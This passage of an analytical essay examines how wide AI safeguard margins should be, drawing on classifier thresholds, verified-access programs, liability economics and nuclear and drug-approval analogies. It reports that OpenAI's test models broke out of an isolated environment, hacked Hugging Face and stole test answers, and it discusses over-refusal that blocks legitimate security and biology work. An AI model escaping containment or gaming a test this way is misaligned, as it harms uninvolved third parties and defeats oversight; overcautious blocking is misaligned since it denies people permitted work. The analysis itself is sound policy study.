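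Both kinds of doubt contribute when a harmless biology question falls back, since the question might be part of something dangerous and the model might be capable enough to help. If the model lacks the dangerous ability, the biology safeguards prevent little harm even when they correctly identify a malicious user, and nearly all the restriction they impose is excess caution. Better tests of the model might reveal this, but a more accurate classifier would not. The uncertainty remained with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic again placed below the higher threshold "with some uncertainty" while keeping the same biological safeguards.

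### Access for verified users

Some requests cannot be classified as safe or harmful by their content alone. A vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon may both need to grow the same pathogen, and they may ask about it in the same words. A better classifier blocks less of the harmless content that resembles these requests, but the developer needs to know who is asking to decide whether to allow the requests themselves.

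Anthropic's access programs supply this information and loosen safeguards one subject at a time. At the June launch, Anthropic gave organisations that defend important software access to Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. It planned a separate program to give a small number of biology researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program or a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

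Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who ask a certain dual-use question intends harm, and vetting admits 95% of legitimate applicants and 1% of malicious ones. About 1 in 950,000 of the people admitted would then intend harm. A developer could reasonably answer the question for that group and refuse it for the public, without making its classifier any more accurate.

Vetting also produces errors. In this example, it turns away one legitimate applicant in twenty, and people who never apply remain subject to the public safeguards. A malicious user might still obtain a verified account, so Anthropic keeps monitoring after it grants access. It requires that all traffic on models of this class be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives.

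Anthropic also offers Claude Security, a product that restricts the task instead of the user. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. When version 5.1 came out, Anthropic made the product available to all Enterprise customers and ran it on Mythos 5.1. These customers can benefit from the model's full ability to find vulnerabilities without having direct access to it. This approach suits work that a developer can define in advance, but it would be harder to build an equivalent for a biologist who doesn't yet know what the next experiment will require.

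## Who pays when margins are wide or narrow

The developer decides how wide a safeguard's margin is, but much of the harm from a bad decision falls on other people. A margin that is too wide mainly hurts people who want to use the system, while one that is too narrow can hurt people who have never heard of it.

| Margin | Who pays | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Too wide | Users with harmless requests | Time, and sometimes the whole task |
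| Too wide | Professionals in guarded subjects | Much of the system's value, or the effort of proving who they are |
| Too wide | People who would have gained from blocked work, such as patients | Treatments or repairs that arrive late or never |
| Too wide | The developer | Customers |
| Too narrow | Victims of accidents and misuse, many of whom never chose the product | Money, data, health or life |
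| Too narrow | The developer | Compensation, reputation and sometimes permission to operate |

### One company that paid both costs

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and internal data. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models had done it. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws, so it had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the classifiers that guard its public products. It relied on isolation, letting the models reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Neither Hugging Face nor these other companies had any part in the test.

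Other developers' wide margins then blocked some of Hugging Face's defensive work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events using leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked them because the work meant submitting real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models only after the attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

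### Why the costs are counted unequally

An accident usually leaves evidence of its cause. Hugging Face could trace the intrusion step by step and report it to the police, and OpenAI responded with stricter controls that it admits slow its research. A blocked task leaves at most a log entry showing that a safeguard fired. Nobody can tell from that entry what the user would have achieved, and there is no record of people who gave up before asking.

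The public sometimes hears about a blocked task because the user complains. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer techtipsy describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Users couldn't see blocks from Fable 5's original safeguard on AI development, so they couldn't complain about them. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) worried that ordinary work, such as training small AI models for a travel app, might count as frontier AI development.

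People who set margins hear more about harm than about lost work, which encourages them to set margins too wide. But a developer that does not pay for harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, has a reason to set margins too narrow. Outsiders also bear part of the loss from blocked work, so making the developer pay for accidents does not always produce the right margin.

Suppose a wider margin would block 10,000 harmless requests but reduce the chance of a $30 million accident. Each blocked request costs the developer $5 in revenue and the user $15.

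| Reduction in the chance of an accident | Expected harm avoided | Total cost of blocks | Best choice overall | Choice if developer pays 10% of harm | Choice if developer pays all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $300,000 | $200,000 | Widen | Leave narrow | Widen |
| 0.4 percentage points | $120,000 | $200,000 | Leave narrow | Leave narrow | Widen |

The developer compares its own $50,000 loss from the blocks with the share of the harm it pays for. If it pays for 10% of the harm, it leaves the margin too narrow in the first row. If it pays for all of the harm, it makes the margin too wide in the second row, because users bear three quarters of the cost of the blocks.

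### Who should be liable

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model whether the developer of an AI system or the professional who uses it should pay when a false answer harms someone else. The model has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, which buyers cannot observe, and sets a price.
2. An expert, such as a doctor, decides whether to buy the system and ask it about a risky action, such as an operation.
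3. If the system recommends the action, the expert can pay to check the answer. A check catches some false answers but not all.
4. The expert takes the risky action or a safe alternative. If the risky action harms the client, whoever is liable pays.

Both parties can prevent harm, the developer by improving accuracy and the expert by checking. If the expert is liable (operator liability), they bear the full cost of a mistake, so they check whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may become careless.

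The paper illustrates this with a risky action that is worth 4 to the expert and has a 30% chance of going wrong. If it does, the client loses 20 and the expert loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of unreliable answers. In this model, accuracy is the share of answers based on sound information, and the rest are no better than a coin toss.

With these values, a liable expert ignores the system if its accuracy is below 14%, checks its favourable answers if accuracy is between 14% and 89%, and trusts them above 89%. An expert who is not liable never checks, because the possible damage to reputation is too small to matter. The table shows the total gain to everyone, after subtracting harm and costs.

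| Accuracy before investment | Total gain if expert is liable | Total gain if developer is liable | Accuracy if developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 | 89% |

In this example, developer liability becomes the better rule once initial accuracy reaches about 65%. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues prove that operator liability can be better only where it leads the expert to check. Once the technology is accurate enough, further investment by the developer is worth more than the checks.

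A third rule makes the expert liable only for failing to check. This can encourage both checking by experts and investment in accuracy by developers, but courts need proof that the expert checked and sometimes of what the check found. It can also lead experts to check too much to avoid liability. And if checks catch most errors, a liable developer expects to pay less in damages, so it may invest less in accuracy.

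The case for developer liability depends on buyers being unable to observe accuracy. If they could, operator liability would produce the right investment and the right amount of checking, so reliable public tests could change which rule is best. The model also assumes that both parties can pay for all the harm they cause, which few companies could do after a catastrophe. Finally, a liable developer in the model can only improve its system or price it out of the market. Real developers can also block selected questions, so liability might lead them to widen their margins instead of improving accuracy.

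### When a weak safety rule backfires

Safety rules can also shift costs between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety and performance first, the specialist adds to both, and they share the revenue.

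In the simplest version, each unit of safety earns 1 in revenue, split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the current 0.5, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist must then supply the full 0.4. The developer's share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises.

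| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's net gain from safety | Specialist's net gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 from specialist | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 from developer, 0.6 from specialist | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

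Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule. A minimum of 0.6 makes it safer, but the specialist pays the whole cost and stays in business only because it still profits from performance. A rule that binds both companies makes the product just as safe and leaves both better off than they would be with no rule, because neither can rely on the other to do its share.

The result depends on the developer moving first and knowing that the specialist will make up any shortfall in safety. The specialist must also be able to do so. A hospital software company can add a filter, but it may be unable to repair a flaw deep inside a model it didn't train. If such a flaw would force the company to abandon the product, the developer has less reason to cut back on safety. Laufer and colleagues prove the effect for one specialist and quadratic costs, provided the market already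 rewards some investment in both safety and performance. They leave competition between several developers or specialists to future work.

### A limited budget of lost usefulness

Even a developer that cares about safety will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this limit as a budget that the developer uses for the measures that add the most safety per unit of usefulness lost.

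Suppose a developer will give up to 5% of a product's usefulness and can choose from three safeguards. The first reduces usefulness by 2% and prevents 6 accidents, the second reduces it by 3% and also prevents 6, and the third reduces it by 5% and prevents 8. The developer chooses the first two and prevents 12 accidents. If researchers halved the loss from each safeguard, the developer could use all three and prevent 20. Persuading the developer to accept a 10% loss would have the same effect.

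The model fits a developer that shares the safety advocate's beliefs but has to move quickly, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. It also fits some developers that disagree with the advocate but will make concessions up to a fixed limit, as long as the advocate chooses them.

According to the essay, the model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then buys whatever satisfies them most cheaply, which may do little for safety. It may choose a measure that outsiders can easily understand and verify over a more effective one. The classifier that Anthropic added in July to block the publicised Amazon technique could be an example, since Anthropic said the technique gave attackers nothing unique. But the classifier may have stopped other attacks too, so it may have been worth the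 money and lost usefulness.

The author would expect a rule that simply capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover to lead to efficient choices, but thinks such a rule is unlikely. They expect companies to impose risks so high that a government that believed the estimates would take much more drastic action than a cap.

Even where the model works, the budget measures usefulness as the developer sees it. A safeguard that ruins the product for a few hundred biologists may barely reduce the developer's revenue, so it counts as a small loss in the budget however much the biologists lose.

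### Whether blocked users leave

A developer has more reason to consider its users' losses if those users can switch to a competitor. In September 2026, as the previous section described, the founder of a routing company told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Anthropic narrowed its safeguards in the same release. It also cut the price of reusing text that Claude had already processed, by 75%, and added privacy protections for businesses, so any customers it kept could have stayed for those reasons instead.

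Individual accounts are equally mixed. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining it*, complained that Claude often suspected bad intentions behind innocent questions. Grush was considering switching to Google's Gemini, whose better value was already tempting, but hesitated because Claude handled long conversations better.

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is clearer evidence that blocked users sometimes move to less guarded models, because the safeguards directly prompted it. But the switch was for one task, and running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials inside the company. Data on users in general are poor. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. Many people download these models because they are cheap to run or easy to modify, so the figure doesn't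 show how many users left a guarded model, or why.

Anthropic's 2026 safeguard changes would allow a better test. If blocks drive people away, programmers doing security work should have left faster than other programmers after the cybersecurity safeguards widened in July, and biologists should have started to return after the biology safeguards narrowed in August. A routing company could check its traffic for this, but no such comparison appears to be public.

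Displacement also affects how much a safeguard protects outsiders. If a malicious user moves to another model, the safeguard helps only to the extent that the other model is less capable or harder to use. techtipsy argues that criminals already use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The Hugging Face attack doesn't support this claim, since the models responsible belonged to a leading company that had loosened their safeguards itself.

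### Who can get verified access

Verified access restores blocked capabilities to approved professionals, but they have to prove they qualify. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, with the following conditions as of early December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense: incident response, malware analysis | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | No default limit | Two days |
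| Red Team: authorised attacks to test security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized: attacks to test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

Individual applicants need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The engineer techtipsy objected to these checks, the wait and the loss of any exemption from data retention. The December rules let organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos keep it for internal work, so the retention requirement applies to everyone else. Anthropic says that nobody needs the program for everyday secure development, such as fixing known problems. If techtipsy's one-line fix was such work, a false positive meant the engineer had to seek verification for something the public model was supposed to allow. Verified users may still run into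 blocks on permitted work.

The rules are harder on small organisations. An established security testing firm can support an application to the Red Team tier with one credential, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or similar document. A freelance tester with no organisation can't apply for this tier.

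Preparing an application also takes more time per person in a small firm. If the paperwork and required security controls take 60 hours, that is 48 minutes per tester in a firm with 75 testers, but 30 hours each in a firm of two. Firms need separate approval to use their access for clients, so the delay can also affect small businesses that hire outside security staff.

These conditions exist because an attacker can easily claim to be a defender, but they work best for people who know in advance that they will need access. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over one weekend, so even a two-day review that began when staff discovered the attack could have finished too late.

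An applicant's location can also count against it. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest security team in a country with a poor legal environment may be unable to overcome the disadvantage of its location with better evidence about its own work.

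Governments can also restrict access by nationality. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks a reversal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and suspended both models worldwide, which cut off Americans as well. The exceptions favoured companies that already had a relationship with Anthropic or the trust of the US government. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. The South China Morning Post (2026), in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, reports that about two weeks after the order, the US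 government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos again to some "trusted" US firms.

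## How to decide the size of a margin

Wide and narrow margins both have drawbacks, so whoever sets a margin has to weigh the risk of making it too wide against the risk of making it too narrow. If it is known how likely and how serious each mistake would be, a short calculation gives the best margin. Usually these estimates are disputed or uncertain, and the choice then depends on how much risk is acceptable and who has the authority to accept it.

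### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let C_b be the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_h the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking the request costs (1 − p)C_b on average, and allowing it costs pC_h. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C_b/(C_b + C_h).

If allowing a harmful request causes 999 times as much loss as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is a 0.1% chance that the request is harmful. Both estimates should count losses to everyone, not only to the developer.

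Under this rule, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if nearly all its flags are false. When 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, 99% of the flags from the detector in the section on refusals were false positives. A flagged request therefore had about a 1% chance of being harmful, which is ten times the threshold, so the developer should block it. In a million requests, wrong blocks would do 9,999 units of harm and correct ones would prevent 98,901. But if answering a harmful request does only 50 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 2% and the developer should let flagged requests through.

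### When the estimate is uncertain

The developer has only an estimate of p. If the estimate can be wrong by up to e, the developer can be sure that p is below the threshold t only when the estimate is below t − e. Once e reaches t, no estimate is low enough, so nothing is allowed.

The table shows the effect of an error of 0.05 percentage points.

| Cost of allowing harm, relative to a wrong block | Threshold t | Allowed estimates | Share of the range lost |
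|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Below 9.95% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 1% | Below 0.95% | 5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | Below 0.05% | 50% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | None | 100% |

If harm would be catastrophic, a check that barely restricts a system when harm is mild would forbid everything. Worse potential harm also calls for more evidence to shrink e. At 95% confidence, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Nobody can test a real catastrophe that often, so the tests have to use stand-ins, and any difference between a stand-in and the real event adds to e.

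A complete shutdown is necessary only if the error is a fixed number of percentage points. If the estimate can instead be wrong by a factor of ten, the developer can still allow any request with an estimate below t/10.

The shutdown also depends on the demand for certainty. A developer minimising expected loss needs only the average of the possible values of p. Suppose a request's risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.16%. The average is 0.08%, so with a threshold of 0.1% the developer should allow the request, even though there is an even chance that its risk exceeds the threshold.

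A developer who minimizes expected cost may still need a margin when the error is lopsided. If the true risk is equally likely to be ten times the estimate or a tenth of it, the average risk is about five times the estimate. The developer should then allow estimates up to 0.02%, compared with 0.01% under the worst-case rule.

The classifier's average error is a poor guide to setting a margin against an attacker, who picks the requests whose risk the classifier underestimates. A margin close to the worst-case error makes more sense against attackers than against random mistakes.

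### Fixed limits on risk

A regulator can also limit the risk directly, without assigning a weight to either mistake. Control engineers call such a limit a chance constraint. For example, a robot may do whatever works best as long as its probability of breaking a safety condition stays below a set value. Similarly, a Neyman-Pearson test in statistics fixes the rate of the more serious error and then makes the other error as rare as possible.

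A fixed limit and the expected-cost rule both set a cutoff on a classifier's score, but the two cutoffs can be very different. In the earlier model, harmless requests have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2 or 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and that missing it is 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

| Average harmful score | Rule | Cutoff | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
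|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Either rule | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | Answer at most 2.3% of harmful requests | 0.0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | Lowest expected cost | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

With the better classifier, the two rules agree. With the worse one, the fixed limit blocks half of all harmless requests, which would minimise expected loss only if a missed harmful request were about 74,000 times as bad as a wrong block. A fixed limit therefore implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a wrong block, and that judgement changes with the quality of the classifier, even if nobody intended it to.

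Fixed limits help when people dispute the costs, because people who can't agree on the price of a death may still agree on a maximum risk. An auditor can test whether a developer meets a limit, whereas a developer that chooses its own figure for C_h can justify almost any threshold. A limit on the share of harmful requests answered also works when nobody knows how common harmful requests are, because testers can measure that share on a set of harmful examples.

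A fixed limit on the risk of each decision doesn't account for the value of the work it blocks. It also doesn't cap the total harm. If each request carries a 0.1% risk of harm, a million requests will include about a thousand harmful ones.

The expected-cost rule can narrow a dispute it can't settle. If one side thinks a missed harmful request is 99 times as bad as a wrong block and the other thinks it is 9,999 times as bad, their thresholds for blocking are a 1% and a 0.01% probability that the request is harmful. Both sides would allow requests below 0.01% and block those above 1%, so they only need to negotiate over the requests in between.

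### Approving drugs by the severity of the disease

Drug regulators face the same choice. Approving an ineffective drug is like letting a harmful request through, and rejecting an effective one is like blocking a harmless request. Clinical trials usually limit an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 2.5%, whatever the disease, and enroll enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance.

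Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding an effective drug from a dying patient. They used data on the burden of each disease in the United States to estimate the harm of both errors, and included the harm to trial participants who receive an ineffective treatment. They then calculated the trial size and pass mark that minimize expected harm for each of 25 leading causes of death. The last column below converts some of their results into the improvement a drug would have to show, in standard errors.

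| Disease | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Improvement required |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 0.59 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 0.97 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 1.40 |
| Usual standard, any disease | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 2.26 |

By this measure, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer. Only about 1% of patients diagnosed at stage IV survive for five years, so they lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work. The standard is too lenient for prostate cancer, so weighing harms can widen a margin as well as narrow one.

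The pattern is more certain than the exact percentages, which depend on contested estimates of harm. The model also assumes that every ineffective drug has side effects, so it overstates the harm of approving those that don't. The people affected also weigh the errors differently. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company that could face lawsuits.

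The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to accommodate this approach. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the draft, acknowledges that the usual criteria for success may not suit such trials. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a law firm's account, a company can keep the 2.5% limit, use the probability that the benefit is large enough to matter, or weigh benefits against risks. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) welcomes the last option, which can account for the harm of rejecting an effective drug, but notes that the draft gives it only one very general paragraph.

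### Paying for a more accurate measurement

Better verification reduces the error e, which recovers some of the operating range lost to the margin. It is worth buying when the value of the recovered range exceeds the combined cost of the verification and of putting that range to use.

From 1974, for example, the standard way to show that a US nuclear reactor's emergency cooling was adequate was to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when it lost coolant. The extra 2% allowed for error in measuring the power, which operators calculate largely from the flow of water into the plant's steam system. By the late 1990s, ultrasonic meters, which time pulses of sound through the water, could measure that flow more accurately.

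The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed the rule in June 2000, in the same issue of the Federal Register as its *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2000). A plant may now assume less than 102% of its licensed power, but never less than 100%, if it can show that its measurement error is smaller. If the cooling is adequate up to 102 units of actual power, a plant with a 2% error can be licensed for 100 units, and one with a 0.6% error can be licensed for 102/1.006, or about 101.4. The safety limit stays at 102, so the whole gain comes from measuring power more accurately.

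In *Final Rule*, a staff paper to the commissioners, Travers (2000) estimated what a typical plant would gain from 1% more power. If the plant could sell the extra electricity, it would earn $2.7 million a year after generating costs. If the plant only used the extra electricity to replace power from gas and oil plants, it would save about $1 million a year. Discounted at 7% a year, the total gain over the 17 years left on an average plant's licence was between $9.8 million and $26 million. The analysis and changes to the plant would cost about $10 million to $15 million.

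The investment was therefore clearly worthwhile at the high end and roughly broke even or lost money at the low end. At the same discount rate, a plant had to gain about $1.0 million to $1.5 million a year to cover its costs. These figures leave out licence renewals. Twenty more years of operation would raise the low estimate from $9.8 million to about $13 million.

Many owners decided it was worth it. NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 73 increases of this kind between 1999 and 2021, each between 0.4% and 1.7%. Together they added about 3,456 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,150 megawatts of electricity, about as much as one large reactor produces. NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists ten more by 2030.

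An inaccurate check can do more damage than keeping the margin it replaces. NRC (2007) reported that ultrasonic meters had led some plants to run about 2.5% above their licensed power, more than the old 2% margin would have covered. NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), an internal note, attributes excess power at six plants to one model, Westinghouse's Crossflow. The plants operated safely, but the NRC suspended its approval of the report that supported the meter's accuracy. A buyer should therefore subtract the expected cost of false assurance from the value of a better check.

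A developer of an AI safeguard may also spend too little on verification because it receives only part of the benefit. In the earlier example, 10,000 wrongly blocked requests cost users $150,000 and the developer $50,000. A better classifier that prevented 60% of those blocks would save $120,000 overall, but only $30,000 for the developer. If the classifier cost $80,000, the total savings would exceed its cost, but the developer would have no financial reason to build it.

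### Narrowing a margin as evidence arrives

A developer can start with a wide margin and narrow it later, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier and as an e-value filter does while a robot is running. This makes most sense when an early mistake would be hard to undo and waiting does little harm.

The nuclear rule shows how a temporary lack of evidence can become a lasting restriction. When the NRC reviewed the 2% margin, it found no explanation of the figure's origin in the 1974 records. The old wording also suggested that the margin might cover errors besides those in measuring power. The NRC had to determine the margin's purpose before it could let plants reduce it. In the meantime, a plant with better instruments needed an exemption. Margins are easier to revise when the people who set them record which errors they cover and what evidence would justify a change.

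A wide margin can also keep a developer from collecting the evidence needed to set it. If a safeguard blocks every doubtful request, the developer never sees what would have happened without the block, and has to learn from simulations, outside testers or a small group of verified users instead. These sources can quickly provide enough evidence about common, minor harms, but not about a catastrophe whose probability must stay below one in a million.

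New evidence should also be able to widen a margin again. In January 2004, the NRC approved an increase in the Fort Calhoun plant's power limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat. The owner then learned that its flow meter might be less accurate than expected. In May, before the plant had used the extra power, the NRC restored the old limit at the owner's request.

### Different margins for different situations

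The expected-cost rule gives different thresholds for subjects with different stakes, so using one threshold for every subject is wasteful. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 0.1% for dangerous subjects and also applies it to a subject where allowing a harmful request is only nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The right threshold for that subject is 10%. If 1% of the requests are harmful, blocking 100 of them means 99 wrong blocks, to prevent harm equivalent to 9.

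The margin can also change with the condition of the instruments. If a plant's new flow meter breaks, the operator has to use a less accurate measurement, and may have to lower the reactor's power until the meter works again. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, proposes a similar arrangement, in which a monitor would compare actual events with the predictions of the system's model and hand control to a more cautious system if the two diverged.

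Varying the margin by subject requires a reliable way to identify the subject of a request. Someone who wants dangerous help has a reason to disguise their request as one about a subject with a looser threshold. The developer therefore needs some margin for misidentified subjects, which reduces the benefit of varying the margin.

### Limited service instead of refusal

Limited answers and fallbacks lower the cost of a false positive but may leave some of the harm.

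Suppose that a wrong refusal costs 1 and a full answer to a harmful request costs 999. A limited answer costs a harmless user 0.2, and in response to a harmful request it still does 50 units of damage. The cheapest choice for each level of risk is then:

| Probability that the request is harmful | With limited answers available | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02% | Full answer | Full answer |
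| 0.02% to 0.1% | Limited answer | Full answer |
| 0.1% to 1.6% | Limited answer | Refusal |
| Above 1.6% | Refusal | Refusal |

The limited answer reduces the total harm from errors, but some harmless users get worse service than before. Because false positives now do less harm, the developer should flag some requests that it would previously have answered in full. An increase in flags after a developer introduces a fallback therefore doesn't prove that the safeguard has become too cautious.

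In this model, a limited answer is worth giving for some requests only if the share of the harm it leaves and the share of the usefulness it removes for a harmless user add up to less than 100%. In the example, those shares are 5% and 20%. A vague answer that leaves 60% of the harm and removes 50% of the usefulness fails this test, so the developer should either answer fully or refuse.

Some machines also have a safe partial mode. A nuclear plant can run at reduced power while engineers fix a measurement problem, and a car can often slow down. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers need another safe mode before they can rely on this policy.

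### Margins on top of margins

Engineers often add a separate worst-case margin for each source of error. Suppose that four independent, normally distributed errors add together, and that each stays within 1 unit 95% of the time. Adding the four margins gives 4 units, but a combined margin of 2 units would cover the total error 95% of the time. The larger margin covers it about 99.99% of the time, far above the 95% target. The smaller margin is safe only if the errors are independent. If they always occur together, the full 4 units are necessary.

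The standard method for nuclear cooling is one such stack. Besides the 2% for power, it adds 20% to a standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown, and it assumes the most damaging single equipment failure. Later experiments suggested that the method overestimated the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. A 1% change in power alters that temperature by only about 15 degrees, so the 2% margin raised the estimate by about 30 degrees.

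The NRC also permits a "best-estimate" method, in which a plant models the accident realistically and accounts for all the uncertainties together. But it does not let plants mix the two methods. A plant that wants credit for realistic assumptions has to analyse everything realistically, even where that doesn't help it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted to let plants with measurement errors above 2% offset the excess against spare caution elsewhere in the calculation. The NRC refused, partly because such adjustments would make reviews much more complex.

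The stacked margins did provide some protection that their designers had not specifically planned. When faulty meters let plants exceed their licensed power by 2.5%, the other margins in the calculation still kept them below the safety limit. A designer who replaces stacked margins with a single combined one should therefore add an explicit allowance for errors that nobody has thought of. That allowance is partly a guess, but the designer can at least see how much of the operating range it takes up and revise it.

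AI safeguards can accumulate in the same way. If three independent filters each block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 5.9%. A developer that tests each filter alone may find each one acceptable and never measure the total.

### Whether guarantees can widen what AI may do

Better verification might both reduce existing losses and open up work that nobody currently trusts AI to do. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, makes this case. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, Ammann argues that AI now produces software far faster than people can check it, so society suffers security failures it doesn't prevent and misses out on useful applications it doesn't adopt.

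The programme aims for AI-written code, designs and control systems to come with quantitative guarantees, such as an upper limit on how much an action raises the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. In some of the relevant fields, a human now has to supervise every step. With a guarantee, AI could work faster in those fields and handle larger systems than a human team could manage. Ammann's examples include balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. AI starts out almost entirely restricted in these fields, so even a conservative guarantee could enlarge its operating envelope.

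Critics object that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts this but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. If the model only sets an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature, and the temperature stays below 50, the guarantee holds even though the model never predicted the actual value.

That answer is right about safety, but less exact models have looser bounds, and a sufficiently cautious model of an electricity grid might allow almost no useful action to be certified. Whether guarantees widen the operating envelope therefore depends on how tight the bounds can become for complicated systems. ARIA's programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is a bet that AI can help people build such models and proofs much faster.

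The people who give permission also have to find a guarantee convincing. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a safety specification. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme now focuses more on making society resilient. It has also moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools.

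### Who should choose the acceptable risk

Every method in this section needs a figure that someone must choose because it can't be calculated, such as the weight given to allowing harm or the highest acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI developers and AI safety organisations have taken over this choice. They write mainly about military uses, where they think talk of an arms race with China has led developers to accept lower standards than those for other dangerous technologies.

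This argument draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr held that in a democracy, a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and society's representatives decide how much to accept. He did propose limits himself, including an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. But this was a recommendation to public decision-makers, not a standard he could apply on his own authority.

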